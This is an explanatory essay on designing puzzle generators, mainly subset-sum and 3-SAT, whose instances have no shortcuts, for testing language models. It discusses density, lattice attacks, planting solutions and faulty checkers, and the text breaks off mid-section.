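# Generating reasoning puzzles that have no shortcuts, and whether they must get harder as solvers improve

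## What a puzzle generator does and what counts as a shortcut

A puzzle generator is a program that produces reasoning problems on demand, together with a way to check the answers. Researchers use generators to test and train language models, and game designers use them to create levels for puzzle games. Many generated problems can be solved by a trivial method, even if they look hard, and a high score on those problems is weak evidence that the solver can reason.

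Subset-sum is a convenient example because its rules are short. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the solver must pick numbers from the list that add up exactly to the target. With the list 11, 18, 25, 39, 46, 52 and the target 103, repeatedly taking the largest number that still fits fails, because 52 and 46 make 98 and nothing on the list fills the gap of 5. So a person has to search. If 52 were in the answer, the other five numbers would have to supply 51, and no combination of them does. Without 52, the remaining numbers add up to 139, which is 36 too many, and the only way to remove 36 is to drop 11 and 25. That leaves 18 + 39 + 46 = 103 as the only solution.

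That list with that target is an *instance*, one concrete puzzle. A *generator* produces instances at random from chosen settings, such as "six numbers below 60". The *solver* is whatever attempts the puzzle, whether a language model, a person or an ordinary algorithm. The *checker* is the program that decides whether a submitted answer is correct. For subset-sum, it only has to confirm that the submitted numbers come from the list, that none is used more often than it appears there, and that they add up to 103.

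*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 44 generated tasks, describes a generator as a function of its settings and a random seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices. Changing the seed produces a new puzzle, while reusing the same settings and seed produces the same puzzle, so another laboratory can repeat a test exactly.

### Why evaluators generate puzzles

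Language models train on web text, which includes the questions and answers of well-known fixed tests, so a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Newly generated instances remove most of that worry. Srivastava and colleagues put the number of possible instances above 10^15 for each of their tasks. If a training collection holds fewer than 10^12 entries, the chance that it contains a given new instance is below 10^12 / 10^15, or one in a thousand.

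The best-known library of generators is *Reasoning Gym*, which Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built mainly for training. It has over 100 tasks, from algebra and graph problems to Sudoku, each with its own checker. The user names a task, a number of instances and a seed, and the library returns questions with answers and a scoring function. One of its simplest tasks is to work out how many legs a sea slug and a deer have in total (four). Other tasks, such as the number game Countdown, have many correct solutions, so the checker must test whether the submitted answer follows the puzzle's rules instead of comparing it with a stored one.

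Generated instances can repeat, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two are identical. Their printed default for prime factorisation draws a number between 2 and 1,000, so the task has at most 999 different questions, and a solver could store the answers. The risk of repetition depends on the settings, but under any settings a model can meet an instance that nobody has seen and still have practised at length on the generator that produced it. The documentation of Reasoning Gym lists NVIDIA's language model Nemotron 3 Super among the projects that build on the library.

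Another attraction is automatic checking, which makes tests of any size inexpensive to run and removes human judgement from the marking. The last is control over difficulty. Reasoning Gym's task of spelling words backwards uses words of 3 to 10 letters in its easy configuration and 5 to 20 in its hard one. Changing such a setting changes the puzzle, but it doesn't show how much harder the puzzle becomes for a given solver. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of puzzles about arguments that defeat one another, describes its fifteen configurations as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Having adjustable settings also prompts the disputed demand that puzzles must keep getting harder as solvers improve.

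### A shortcut depends on the purpose of the test

A *shortcut* is a way to get credit for an answer without doing the reasoning the designer wanted the puzzle to require. The definition has to depend on the designer's purpose.

Consider dynamic programming, the textbook algorithm for subset-sum. It keeps a record of every total that some selection of the numbers can reach. At the start that is only 0. The number 11 adds the total 11, the number 18 adds 18 and 29, and so on down the list. Once the list is finished, the algorithm looks up whether the target is in the record and traces back which numbers produced it. For six numbers this is no great saving, as there are only 64 possible selections to try. With 50 numbers and a target of 1,000, the record takes about 50,000 small steps, while the possible selections number more than 10^15. (Very large numbers make the record unmanageable.)

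A solver that can run code needs perhaps ten lines for this. Those lines are a shortcut if the puzzle is meant to test patient search by hand, but they are a fair answer if it is meant to test programming, in which case a solver that tried the selections one by one should score lower. Allowing tools therefore changes what a score measures. When Srivastava and colleagues took tools away from three OpenAI models from 2025, the smaller models lost more accuracy on the study's hardest suite. Accuracy fell by 17% for GPT-5, 28% for GPT-5-mini and 48% for GPT-5-nano.

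*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use shortcuts, whereas puzzle designers usually try to remove them. A person with a feel for numbers computes 98 × 14 as (100 − 2) × 14, and sees that 73 × 14 has no similar shortcut. A model that does the long multiplication gets the right product without showing this skill. Each problem therefore comes in matched versions with a strong shortcut, a weak one or none, and the scoring records how often a model uses the shortcut as well as whether its answer is right.

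Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is intended to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language-model benchmarks, which are often meant to measure something as loosely defined as "reasoning". A puzzle with a shortcut has poor construct validity for any solver that finds the shortcut.

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something slightly different by "shortcut". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. They grant that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but failure under new conditions still identifies a shortcut. Dynamic programming is not a shortcut under this definition, because it returns correct answers on every subset-sum list whose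 record fits in memory, however the test changes. A definition from game design fits generated puzzles better.

### Shortcut solutions in Refraction

*Refraction* is a puzzle game that teaches fractions. Players route laser beams across a grid from sources to targets, using pieces that bend, split and combine the beams, and each target requires a particular fraction of power. Smith, Butler and Popović use the term "shortcut solution" in *Quantifying over Play* for any play the designer would find undesirable, whether or not it is short.

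One of the team's own levels had a shortcut. The designer wanted players to build 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12, and placed two spare 1/6 sources on the board to catch learners who add the numerators and denominators separately and so believe that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. But because 1/6 equals 2/12, a player could connect a single spare source to the target without adding anything. The team didn't notice this until much later.

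Knowing that a level has one good solution, then, is not enough. Smith and colleagues wanted a guarantee about all of them, and wrote the generator's task as a formula:

∃ s, p ∀ t ( Solves(s, p) ∧ [ Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p) ] )

In words, the task is to find a puzzle *p* and a reference solution *s* that solves it, such that every possible solution *t* uses the concept the level is meant to teach. Their solver combines proposing puzzles with testing them for shortcuts. Whenever the test finds a shortcut, that counterexample becomes a new constraint on later proposals, which rules out whole families of candidates. They rejected the more obvious design, in which one program proposes solvable puzzles and another discards those with shortcuts. They considered it wasteful because the first program would keep offering variations of an idea that fails for the same reason. The combined search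 covers the entire space of play without checking each arrangement individually. On a laptop from around 2011, it took 7 seconds to produce a level that requires a splitter and a combiner, and about two and a half minutes to produce one that requires the player to join every piece into a single network.

The method does not work for subset-sum without changes. A finished Refraction board shows how the player solved it, since anyone can see whether two beams meet in a combiner. A subset-sum answer such as "18, 39, 46" looks the same whether the solver searched, ran a program or guessed, so the designer has to work out which low-effort methods would have solved that instance.

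### Where shortcuts get in

They can enter through a single instance, through a pattern across the whole set, or through the checker.

A *degenerate instance* is one that a trivial method solves because of some accident in its numbers or structure. If the puzzle above keeps its six numbers but has a target of 98, the greedy method that failed before succeeds in two steps, 52 and 46. Stojanovski and colleagues print another example, without remarking on it, in a sample from their "acre" task. The task shows which groups of objects switch on a detector's light and then asks about a new group. In the sample, the new group is a yellow rubber cylinder, and the first line of evidence shows that a yellow rubber cylinder turns the light on, so the solver only has to copy the answer. A generator can catch some of these instances by testing each candidate before release. *ArgGYM*, for example, rejects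 any puzzle that fails to exhibit the kind of reasoning its task is about.

Patterns across a set are harder to spot, because every instance may be sound on its own. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the objects moved. A subset-sum generator has the same flaw if it always builds its target from exactly three of the six numbers, because a solver that notices this has only 20 selections to try instead of 64. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) suggests checking whether any answers dominate the set and whether crude guessers can beat chance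 using only the wording, length or formatting of the question.

When the checker is faulty, the solver doesn't need even that effort. Sileo and colleagues found a faulty checker in Reasoning Gym, in a task about whether a pattern in the grid simulation Game of Life halts. The checker converts both the submitted answer and the stored answer from text into truth values before comparing them. In Python, any nonempty text converts to "true", including the word "False". Any nonempty submission therefore matches the stored answer and earns full credit, even if it is wrong or nonsense. Sileo and colleagues maintain a competing library, so their audit as a whole calls for some caution, but a reader can confirm this defect from the code they examined.

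These shortcuts also need different remedies. Removing degenerate instances one at a time doesn't remove a pattern that runs across the whole set, and improving the puzzles doesn't fix a checker that accepts any answer.

### NP-completeness and random instances

Puzzle designers like NP-complete problems such as subset-sum because solving them may take a long search, while checking an answer is quick. However, it is easy to infer too much from the fact that a problem is NP-complete.

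NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, because a program can quickly rewrite any problem in NP as an instance of any NP-complete problem. A fast general method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

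The label applies to a general problem with instances of every size, not to a single puzzle. It also describes only the *worst case*, which is how hard the hardest instances are. A generator draws instances at random, so its puzzles depend on *average-case* hardness, which is how hard a typical draw is and can be very different from worst-case hardness.

Three-colouring, an NP-complete problem, is a clear example. Given some points with lines between certain pairs, the solver must say whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Suppose a generator takes 20 points and draws a line between each pair with probability 1/2. Any four points with lines between all of them need four colours, so finding one such group proves that the answer is "no". There are 4,845 ways to choose four points out of 20, and each group has all six of its lines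 with probability 1/64, so an average instance contains about 76 such groups. Nearly every instance has the answer "no", so a solver that always says "no" would score almost perfectly.

Published labels also need checking. Srivastava and colleagues label their whole hard suite "NP-complete", including the Tower of Hanoi, where a short recursive rule gives every move. The solution for eight disks is long, at 255 moves, but not hard to find. The suite also includes the problem of finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, which the suite's own checker solves quickly by dynamic programming.

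Refraction is a more extreme case of the gap between worst-case difficulty and difficulty in practice. Smith and colleagues proved that generating shortcut-free puzzles, in their general formulation, is complete for NP^NP, a class widely believed to be harder than NP. Even a machine that could answer any NP question in one step would still have to do a guess-and-check search. Yet their laptop produced the levels in seconds or minutes. For subset-sum, too, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a random list is hard. That depends on how many numbers the generator draws and how large they can be.

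## Choosing subset-sum numbers that defeat the easy methods

A random subset-sum instance can be easy because its particular numbers and target happen to reveal the answer, or because the generator's settings make almost every instance easy. A few lines of code can detect the first problem in individual instances. The second is more serious, since the only fix is to change how many numbers the generator draws or how large they can be.

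### Accidents in the numbers

The numbers 11, 18, 25, 39, 46 and 52 add up to 191. If the target is 0, the solver picks nothing, and if it is 191, the solver picks everything. Lagarias and Odlyzko set both cases aside as trivial in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems* (1985), and a generator should reject them.

Targets close to zero or to the total are nearly as bad. With a target of 29, the numbers 39, 46 and 52 are too large to use, and 11 + 18 is soon found among the other three. A target of 162 is just as easy, because the numbers left out must add up to 29, so 39, 46 and 52 must all be included. *Improved Low-Density Subset Sum Algorithms*, by Coster, Joux and colleagues, shows that if *n* numbers have the total *t*, any target below *t*/*n* or above *t* − *t*/*n* lets the solver decide at least one number immediately. For this list the limits are about 32 and 159. A stricter test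 crosses out every number larger than the target, includes every number larger than the total minus the target, and repeats until nothing changes. The generator then rejects the instance if few numbers remain undecided.

Sometimes one or two numbers are enough to reach the target. For example, 46 is itself on the list, and 64 is both 18 + 46 and 25 + 39. To find such pairs, the generator takes each number in turn and looks up whether the target minus that number is also on the list. Testing triples is also quick, as 50 numbers have only 19,600 of them. The generator should then run the same tests on the total minus the target, because a solution that uses nearly all the numbers is easy to find from the few it leaves out. For example, a solver can reach 148 by leaving out 18 and 25, since 191 − 148 = 43. Solutions that use about half the numbers avoid both problems.

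Repeated numbers shrink the search. In the list 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 23, only the number of twenties matters, so the solver has 12 distinct choices instead of 64. If the target is 83, its last digit shows that 23 must be included, which leaves 60, or three twenties. A puzzle generator can avoid this by drawing numbers without repeats from a range much larger than the list.

A list is also easy if each number is larger than the sum of all those before it, as in 3, 5, 10, 20, 41, 83. Suppose the target is 103. The numbers below 83 add up to only 79, so 83 must be included, which leaves 20. The number 41 is too large, and the numbers below 20 add up to only 18, so 20 must be included too. The greedy method never makes a mistake on such a list. Random draws almost never produce one, but a designer might choose one deliberately because no two of its subsets have the same sum, so every solution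 is unique. The generator therefore sorts the numbers, compares each with the sum of the smaller ones, and rejects the list if the larger numbers keep exceeding that sum. Disguising the structure is risky, because the disguise can be broken. In the 1970s Merkle and Hellman built a cipher on lists of this kind, scrambled by multiplication and remainders, and Lagarias and Odlyzko recount that Shamir announced a way to break its basic version in 1982.

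Remainders can settle part of the answer. In the list 10, 20, 35, 45, 50, 52, only 52 is not a multiple of 5, so any solution for a target of 97, which is not a multiple of 5, must include 52. If every number is even and the target is odd, there is no solution. If all the numbers and the target share a divisor, dividing them by it gives a puzzle with smaller numbers and the same answer.

The list 11, 18, 25, 39, 46, 52 with the target 103 has a hidden flaw of this type. Every number except 52 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and the target leaves 5. Sums of one, two, three, four and five of those numbers leave remainders of 4, 1, 5, 2 and 6, so a solution without 52 must use exactly three. A solution with 52 would need four others to leave the right remainder, but 52 plus the smallest four is 145, which is over the target. The solver therefore has 10 selections to try instead of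 64. The five numbers are 4 plus 7 times 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the solver only has to find three of those multipliers that add up to 13.

A workable test divides each number in the list by every whole number from 2 to about 20, groups the numbers by remainder, and rejects the list if one group holds all but one or two of them. Very few lists of 20 random numbers fail. Dividing by 2 rejects about one list in 2,500, and the other divisors reject far fewer. Lists of six numbers often fail, which is a reason to prefer longer lists.

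### Three ways to search

Passing all these tests doesn't make an instance hard, because there are general methods that need no accident.

One easy method is greedy choice with repair. If the greedy method stops 5 short of 103 with 52 and 46, the solver looks for a swap that closes the gap, such as replacing 52 with 18 and 39. The method does well when many subsets hit the target. Suppose 20 numbers range up to 100 and the solver has picked ten at random whose sum is a few units off the target. There are 2,025 ways to swap two of these for two of the others, and about 14 of them should close the gap. If the numbers range up to a million, the chance that even one of these swaps works is below one in 700.

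Dynamic programming, which keeps a record of every reachable total, works well when the numbers are small. In *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko Algorithm for Average-Case Subset Sum* (2026), Joux and Węgrzycki credit it to Richard Bellman. The number of steps is roughly the count of numbers times the target. For 20 numbers up to 100 and a target near 500, that is about 10,000 steps. For 20 numbers up to 2^20 (1,048,576), a mid-range target is around 5 million, so the method takes about 100 million steps. Trying all 1,048,576 subsets would be faster.

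Some versions are faster when the numbers are small. In *G*, a worked answer to a programming contest problem, cai_lw recommends one that Pisinger published in 1999. It takes about *n* times the largest number in steps, compared with up to *n*² times for the basic method, and fits in about 20 lines of code.

Meet-in-the-middle, which Horowitz and Sahni published in 1974, works well when there are few numbers, however large they are. The solver splits the list in two, writes down every sum that each half can make, and looks for one sum from each side that together make the target. The half 11, 18, 25 gives

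0, 11, 18, 25, 29, 36, 43, 54

and the half 39, 46, 52 gives

0, 39, 46, 52, 85, 91, 98, 137.

The only pair that makes 103 is 18 + 85, and 85 came from 39 + 46. The solver has written down 16 sums instead of 64. For 50 numbers, the solver writes down two lists of 2^25 sums, or 67 million in all, instead of more than 10^15. Sorting both lists makes the matching quick.

### How many solutions to expect

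Greedy repair depends on how many subsets hit the target, and a generator can estimate that before it draws a single number.

A random subset includes each number on the list with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Each number *a* then adds either 0 or *a* to the subset's sum with equal probability, so its contribution has a variance of *a*²/4. Because the choices are independent, the variances add, and the standard deviation σ of the subset's sum is half the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares.

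With enough numbers, the possible sums follow a bell curve centred on half the total. Near the centre, the chance of landing on any particular whole number is about 1/(σ√(2π)). There are 2^*n* subsets, all equally likely, so the expected number that hit a mid-range target is

2^*n* / (σ√(2π)).

If the numbers are spread evenly from 1 to *M*, their squares average about *M*²/3. That makes σ about *M*√(*n*/12), and the expected number of solutions becomes

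2^*n* / (*M*√(π*n*/6)).

For 20 numbers with *M* = 100, σ is about 130 and the formula gives roughly 3,200 solutions. With *M* = 2^20, it gives about 0.3. The solution that the generator builds in is additional, so most instances with *M* = 2^20 have one solution and some have two or three.

The estimate is crude for very short lists and fails if the numbers share a divisor. It drops as the target moves away from the centre, to about 61% of the central value at one standard deviation and 14% at two. For the six-number list above, it gives 0.6, and the target 103 has one solution.

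*Density* is the count of numbers, *n*, divided by the base-2 logarithm of the largest number, which is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write it. Twenty numbers up to 2^20 have a density of about 1, and twenty numbers up to 100 have a density of about 3. High density means many solutions. At a density of exactly 1, *M* equals 2^*n* and the formula reduces to 1/√(π*n*/6), which is about 0.3 for 20 numbers and 0.2 for 50.

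Researchers often say that density 1 means one expected solution, as Li (2025) does in *From Subset-Sum to Decoding*. Li's version of the problem keeps only the remainder of each sum after division by 2^*n*, which spreads the 2^*n* subsets evenly over 2^*n* possible values, averaging one per value. Puzzles use ordinary sums, which spread over a wider range, so their expected number of solutions is lower.

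### Lattice reduction and large numbers

According to the formula, making the numbers very large should leave the built-in solution as the only one that adds up to the target. That blocks greedy repair and dynamic programming, but it makes the puzzle vulnerable to a different attack.

Lagarias and Odlyzko turn the puzzle into a geometric one. They write a row of figures for each number. In the six-number example, a simplified row for 18 is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 18), with a 1 to mark its position on the list and the number itself at the end. A last row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 103), holds the target. A *lattice* is the set of all rows that one can make by adding and subtracting such rows any whole number of times. Adding the rows for 18, 39 and 46 and subtracting the target row gives

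(0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0).

This row gives the solution. It is also very short, since its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √3. Most other combinations are longer, because they have a nonzero last entry or use larger multiples. So the solver looks for short rows. The standard tool is the LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, which quickly rewrites a set of rows as shorter ones that generate the same lattice.

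The attack can fail when other short rows exist. In the example, 11 − 18 − 39 + 46 = 0, which gives the row (1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). Its length is 2, only slightly more than √3, and it gives no information about the target. Such coincidences are common among small numbers but rare among large ones, so the method suits low density. Repeated numbers create the shortest of these unhelpful rows, with a single 1 and a single −1. They make a list easier to search but can make it harder for this method, although Lagarias and Odlyzko found examples where the method still succeeded.

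Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that for almost all instances with a density below 0.645, the solution is the shortest row in the lattice. Coster and colleagues raised the limit to 0.9408 by replacing the zeros in the target row with halves. Every entry of the solution row then becomes ½ or −½, so in the six-number example its length falls from √3 to about 1.22. The nuisance row doesn't involve the target row, so its length stays at 2 and the gap between the two widens.

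Both limits assume a perfect way to find the shortest row, and LLL guarantees only a fairly short one. For LLL itself, Lagarias and Odlyzko proved success only up to a much lower density, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Joux and Węgrzycki doubled that proven bound. Their method also needs only one round of lattice reduction per list, after which it can test any target quickly. If a generator keeps one low-density list and changes only the target, every puzzle after the first therefore takes very little computation to solve.

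In experiments the method does much better than the proofs guarantee. With 20 numbers and up to five attempts per instance, Lagarias and Odlyzko solved all 50 instances at a density of 0.67 and 36 of 50 at 0.83. With 30 numbers, they solved 19 of 50 at 0.83. Coster and colleagues used their improved lattice on 66 numbers and solved all 20 instances at a density of 0.66, but only a quarter at 0.87.

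The size of the solution also matters. Lagarias and Odlyzko estimate that their own limit rises from 0.645 to 0.94 if the solution uses only a quarter of the numbers, because a row with fewer ones is shorter. The limit rises equally if the solution uses three quarters, since the method also tries the total minus the target.

### The settings of two published generators

*NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite for training and testing language models on ten hard problems, including subset-sum. In its version of subset-sum, the model must find the largest subset that sums to the target. Any subset with the right sum counts as a success, and a separate measure compares the subset's size with a reference solution's.

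*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC; Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 25 problems, including subset-sum at 13 levels. Its subset-sum generator guarantees at least one solution but does not rule out others.

Applying the formula to both sets of settings gives the following figures.

| Setting | Count of numbers | Largest number | Density | Expected solutions at a mid-range target |
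|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP-Engine, easy | 5–10 | 5 | 2.2–4.3 | 3–78 |
| NP-Engine, medium | 8–12 | 10 | 2.4–3.6 | 12–150 |
| NP-Engine, hard | 12–15 | 15 | 3.1–3.8 | 100–740 |
| NP-Engine, benchmark | 15–20 | 15 | 3.8–5.1 | 740–21,000 |
| NPPC, level 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| NPPC, level 2 | 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 4 |
| NPPC, level 3 | 20 | 200 | 2.6 | 1,600 |
| NPPC, level 4 | 40 | 400 | 4.6 | 6 × 10^8 |
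| NPPC, level 5 | 80 | 800 | 8.3 | 2 × 10^20 |
| NPPC, level 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 18 | 8 × 10^55 |
| NPPC, level 13 | 600 | 2,000 | 55 | 10^176 |

Puzzles from all four NP-Engine settings have many solutions, and those from the benchmark setting have the most. The intended solution in the benchmark setting uses 10 to 15 of the 15 to 20 numbers, so the target is usually above the middle of the range of possible sums, but this reduces the number of solutions only modestly. With 18 numbers and 12 in the intended solution, about 2,500 subsets still add up to a typical target.

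The ranges also allow some of the accidents described above. At every NP-Engine level, the shortest list is no longer than the largest permitted solution, so the answer can be the whole list. The longer benchmark lists must contain repeats, since 16 numbers from 1 to 15 can't all be different.

Asking for the largest subset adds some difficulty, because the solver can't stop at the first subset that works. But when the numbers are small, the largest subset is easy to find too. The solver adds numbers from the smallest upwards until the next one would overshoot the target. No valid subset can contain more numbers than that, so if one or two swaps then bring the sum to the target, the solver knows the answer is the best possible. In the example Li and colleagues give, the numbers are 2, 3, 7, 8, 5 and the target is 10. Taking the smallest first gives 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, without any swaps.

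Even so, language models have struggled with puzzles like these. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found a valid answer to only 14.7% of the problems in a category that combines subset-sum with two similar tasks. A small open model rose from 26.7% to 93.7% in the same category after training on problems from the test suite's own generators. These figures don't isolate subset-sum, but they suggest that puzzles a short program solves easily can still be hard for a model working in text. A low score on such a puzzle may reflect mistakes in arithmetic or bookkeeping more than a failure to search.

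In NPPC, only level 1 will usually have a single solution. Level 2 has a handful, level 3 has over a thousand, and from level 6 upwards the expected number exceeds 10^26. At higher levels, the solver has a longer list to read and more additions to get right, while the share of subsets that sum to the target stays fairly large, at about one in 35,000 for level 13.

Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly because a model that can run code could directly solve problems that have fast algorithms. But subset-sum has a fast algorithm at these settings. Level 13 has a mid-range target of around 300,000, so plain dynamic programming needs about 180 million small steps, which a compiled program can finish in about a second. Pisinger's version needs on the order of a million steps.

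### Why density near 1 is the usual choice

Below a density of about 0.94, lattice reduction may solve the puzzle. Well above 1, there are many solutions that a solver could find by chance, and the numbers may be small enough for dynamic programming. Designers therefore usually aim for a density of about 1 by letting the numbers range up to roughly 2^*n*, or about a million for 20 numbers and a billion for 30.

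Theory supports this for random instances. *Dense Subset Sum may be the hardest* (Austrin, Kaski and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof by Impagliazzo and Naor that random instances are hardest at density 1. The paper's own result is about the worst case, so it doesn't contradict this, despite the title. Meet-in-the-middle takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, and it is not known whether any algorithm can solve every instance in 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* below one half. The paper proves that if an algorithm can do this for every instance with a density of at least 1.003, then one can do it for every instance of any density.

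Their proof depends on the largest number of subsets that share the same sum. They have a faster algorithm for lists where that number stays clearly below 2^(0.5*n), and another for lists where it reaches 2^(0.661*n). The unsolved lists fall between these bounds, with a very large number of subsets sharing one sum. These lists matter little for a generator that draws numbers evenly and sets a mid-range target. Austrin and colleagues point out that in a dense instance with a random target, the exponentially many solutions are easy to exploit. The practical gain is also tiny. For lists with nearly all sums distinct, their running time is 2^(0.49991*n), which would save about 0.3% of the work at 50 numbers.

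So the paper doesn't give a puzzle designer a reason to use small numbers. It does show that density alone is a poor guide to the hardness of a specially constructed list. (It also measures density by the target instead of the largest number, which gives slightly lower values for short lists.)

A designer who wants fewer accidental solutions has to use a density slightly below 1. With 20 numbers, drawing from a range up to about 3.2 million gives a density of 0.92 and cuts the expected number of extra solutions from 0.3 to 0.1. That density is just inside the range of the improved lattice method, but this hardly matters with only 20 numbers, because a computer can solve a puzzle that short at any density.

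### Code still solves 20 to 50 numbers

Twenty numbers have about a million subsets, and a simple program can try them all in a second or so. Meet-in-the-middle stores 65,536 sums for 30 numbers and about 2 million for 40. For 50 numbers it stores 67 million, which take up around half a gigabyte at eight bytes each and fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. A refinement by Schroeppel and Shamir takes about as long but needs only four lists of about 2^(*n*/4) sums each, or a few thousand sums per list for 50 numbers.

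None of these programs depends on an accident in the numbers or on a density far from 1. A 50-number puzzle at density 1 therefore tests whether a solver that can run code knows or can work out meet-in-the-middle. The same puzzle is hard for a person or a model without tools, because even with 20 numbers, meet-in-the-middle means writing down 2,048 sums of up to seven or eight digits.

Making the list longer eventually stops meet-in-the-middle, which would have to write down about 2 × 10^15 sums for 100 numbers. *Improved Quantum Algorithms for Subset Sum and k-SUM* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a best running time for solving every possible instance on a non-quantum computer that improves on meet-in-the-middle only by a factor of about √*n*, which is 10 at 100 numbers. For random instances at density 1, however, Li estimates a running time of about 2^(0.24*n*). For 100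 numbers that is 2^24, or 17 million, multiplied by factors that the estimate leaves out and that could be large. The estimate also assumes something about how evenly the intermediate sums spread out. The numbers in a 100-number puzzle at density 1 are about 30 digits long, so a solver without tools has to add about fifty of them without error to check one candidate answer.

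## Building in a solution without revealing it

If a generator draws 100 numbers and a random target, its designer has no easy way to find out whether any subset adds up to the target. Generators therefore usually *plant* a solution by choosing a subset first and using its sum as the target. The designer then knows that the puzzle is solvable without having solved it, which is also what cryptographers want from a one-way function. Without that guarantee, an evaluator may mark a solver wrong for failing an impossible puzzle, as happened with some River Crossing puzzles.

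The alternative to planting a solution is to write the puzzle first and solve it afterwards. *PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2025) starts from 86 hand-encoded puzzles, varies the quantities and conditions at random, and runs the constraint solver Z3 to find each answer. Few of the resulting 83,657 puzzles are hard, because puzzles with more conditions and larger values are more often unsolvable. The method also can't produce a puzzle that is too hard for Z3. Planting avoids both limits, but a poorly designed generator leaves traces of the solution in the puzzle.

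### Traces in subset-sum

Suppose a generator draws the solution numbers from 1 to 60 and the other numbers, the decoys, from 1 to 600. It might produce 18, 39, 46, 211, 340, 478 with the target 103. Every decoy is larger than the target, so a solver can rule them all out and is left with the solution. Large solution numbers and small decoys are just as bad, because they put the target close to the total of all the numbers. Even when the two ranges overlap, a number's size is evidence about whether it belongs to the solution.

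A similar trace appears when the designer fixes the target in advance. To reach 103, the generator might draw 11 and 18 and then add 74 to make up the difference. If all the other numbers are below 60, the 74 stands out.

A fixed subset size shrinks the search, since only 15,504 of the 1,048,576 subsets of twenty numbers contain exactly five. Even a solver who isn't told the size may be able to infer it from the target. If the numbers range up to 2^20, five of them add up to about 2.6 million on average and ten to about 5.2 million.

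List order can reveal the whole answer. A generator that writes the solution first and then appends the decoys produces 18, 39, 46, 11, 25, 52. A solver adding from the left reaches the target, 103, after two additions. A model trained on thousands of such puzzles could learn to add from the left without learning to search.

The following procedure avoids all of these traces:

1. Draw all the numbers from one range, without repeats.
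2. Flip a fair coin for each number to decide whether it goes into the subset.
3. Add up the subset and use the sum as the target.
4. Shuffle the list, and store the subset separately from the puzzle.

The coin flips already scatter the solution across the list, so the shuffle only protects against programming mistakes. The coin flips also make every subset equally likely to be planted. If three subsets of the finished list reach the target, each is equally likely to be the planted one, so even a solver that has read the generator's code can't tell which it was.

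This stays true when the generator rejects some instances, as long as the rejection rule depends only on the list and the target. A rule about the planted subset would let a solver skip the subsets the rule forbids. A designer who wants solutions of medium size should therefore reject extreme targets instead of very small or very large subsets. Few rejections are necessary, since a subset chosen by 20 coin flips has between 7 and 13 numbers about 88% of the time.

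Planting still changes which puzzles appear. A list and target with two solutions can come from planting either one, so the generator produces it twice as often as a list and target with one solution that would otherwise be equally likely. This hardly matters for subset-sum at a density near 1, where few puzzles have more than two or three solutions. In problems where the number of solutions varies enormously between random instances, the same effect can expose the answer.

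### Why a majority vote works on 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause joins three *literals* with "or", and each literal is a variable or its negation. For example, "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇" fails only if x₁ is false, x₄ is true and x₇ is false. The obvious way to plant a solution is to choose a random assignment *A*, generate random clauses, and throw away every clause that *A* violates.

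For any three variables there are eight patterns of negation. The generator discards the one in which all three literals are false under the hidden assignment *A*. Of the other seven, three have one literal that is true under *A*, three have two, and one has three. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 true literals out of 21, so each literal is true under *A* with probability 12/21 = 4/7.

A solver can exploit this by setting each variable to true if it appears more often plain than negated, and to false otherwise. Random 3-SAT formulas stop being solvable at about 4.25 clauses per variable, where each variable appears about 13 times. At that density, this majority vote gets roughly 70% of the variables right, rising to about 87% at 20 clauses per variable and over 99% at 100. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that such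 a vote solves naively planted formulas in linear time.

With fewer clauses, the same bias guides local search. WalkSAT is a local search program that repeatedly flips a variable in some violated clause. In *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*, Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues found that it easily solved naively planted formulas with 10,000 variables. Its running time grew only as the number of variables raised to a power of about 1.58.

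Planting favours puzzles with many solutions, which explains why it weakens 3-SAT but not subset-sum. Solutions to a random 3-SAT formula tend to form clumps, so some formulas have vastly more solutions than others. As Achlioptas, Jia and Moore point out in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, naive planting strongly favours formulas with many solutions clustered around the planted solution *A*. A solver that drifts towards the cluster is therefore likely to find one.

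### Removing the bias

Achlioptas and colleagues also hide the opposite of *A*, in which every variable has the other value. The generator then discards the pattern that *A* violates and the pattern that its opposite violates. In the remaining six, 9 of the 18 literals agree with *A*, so the vote is useless.

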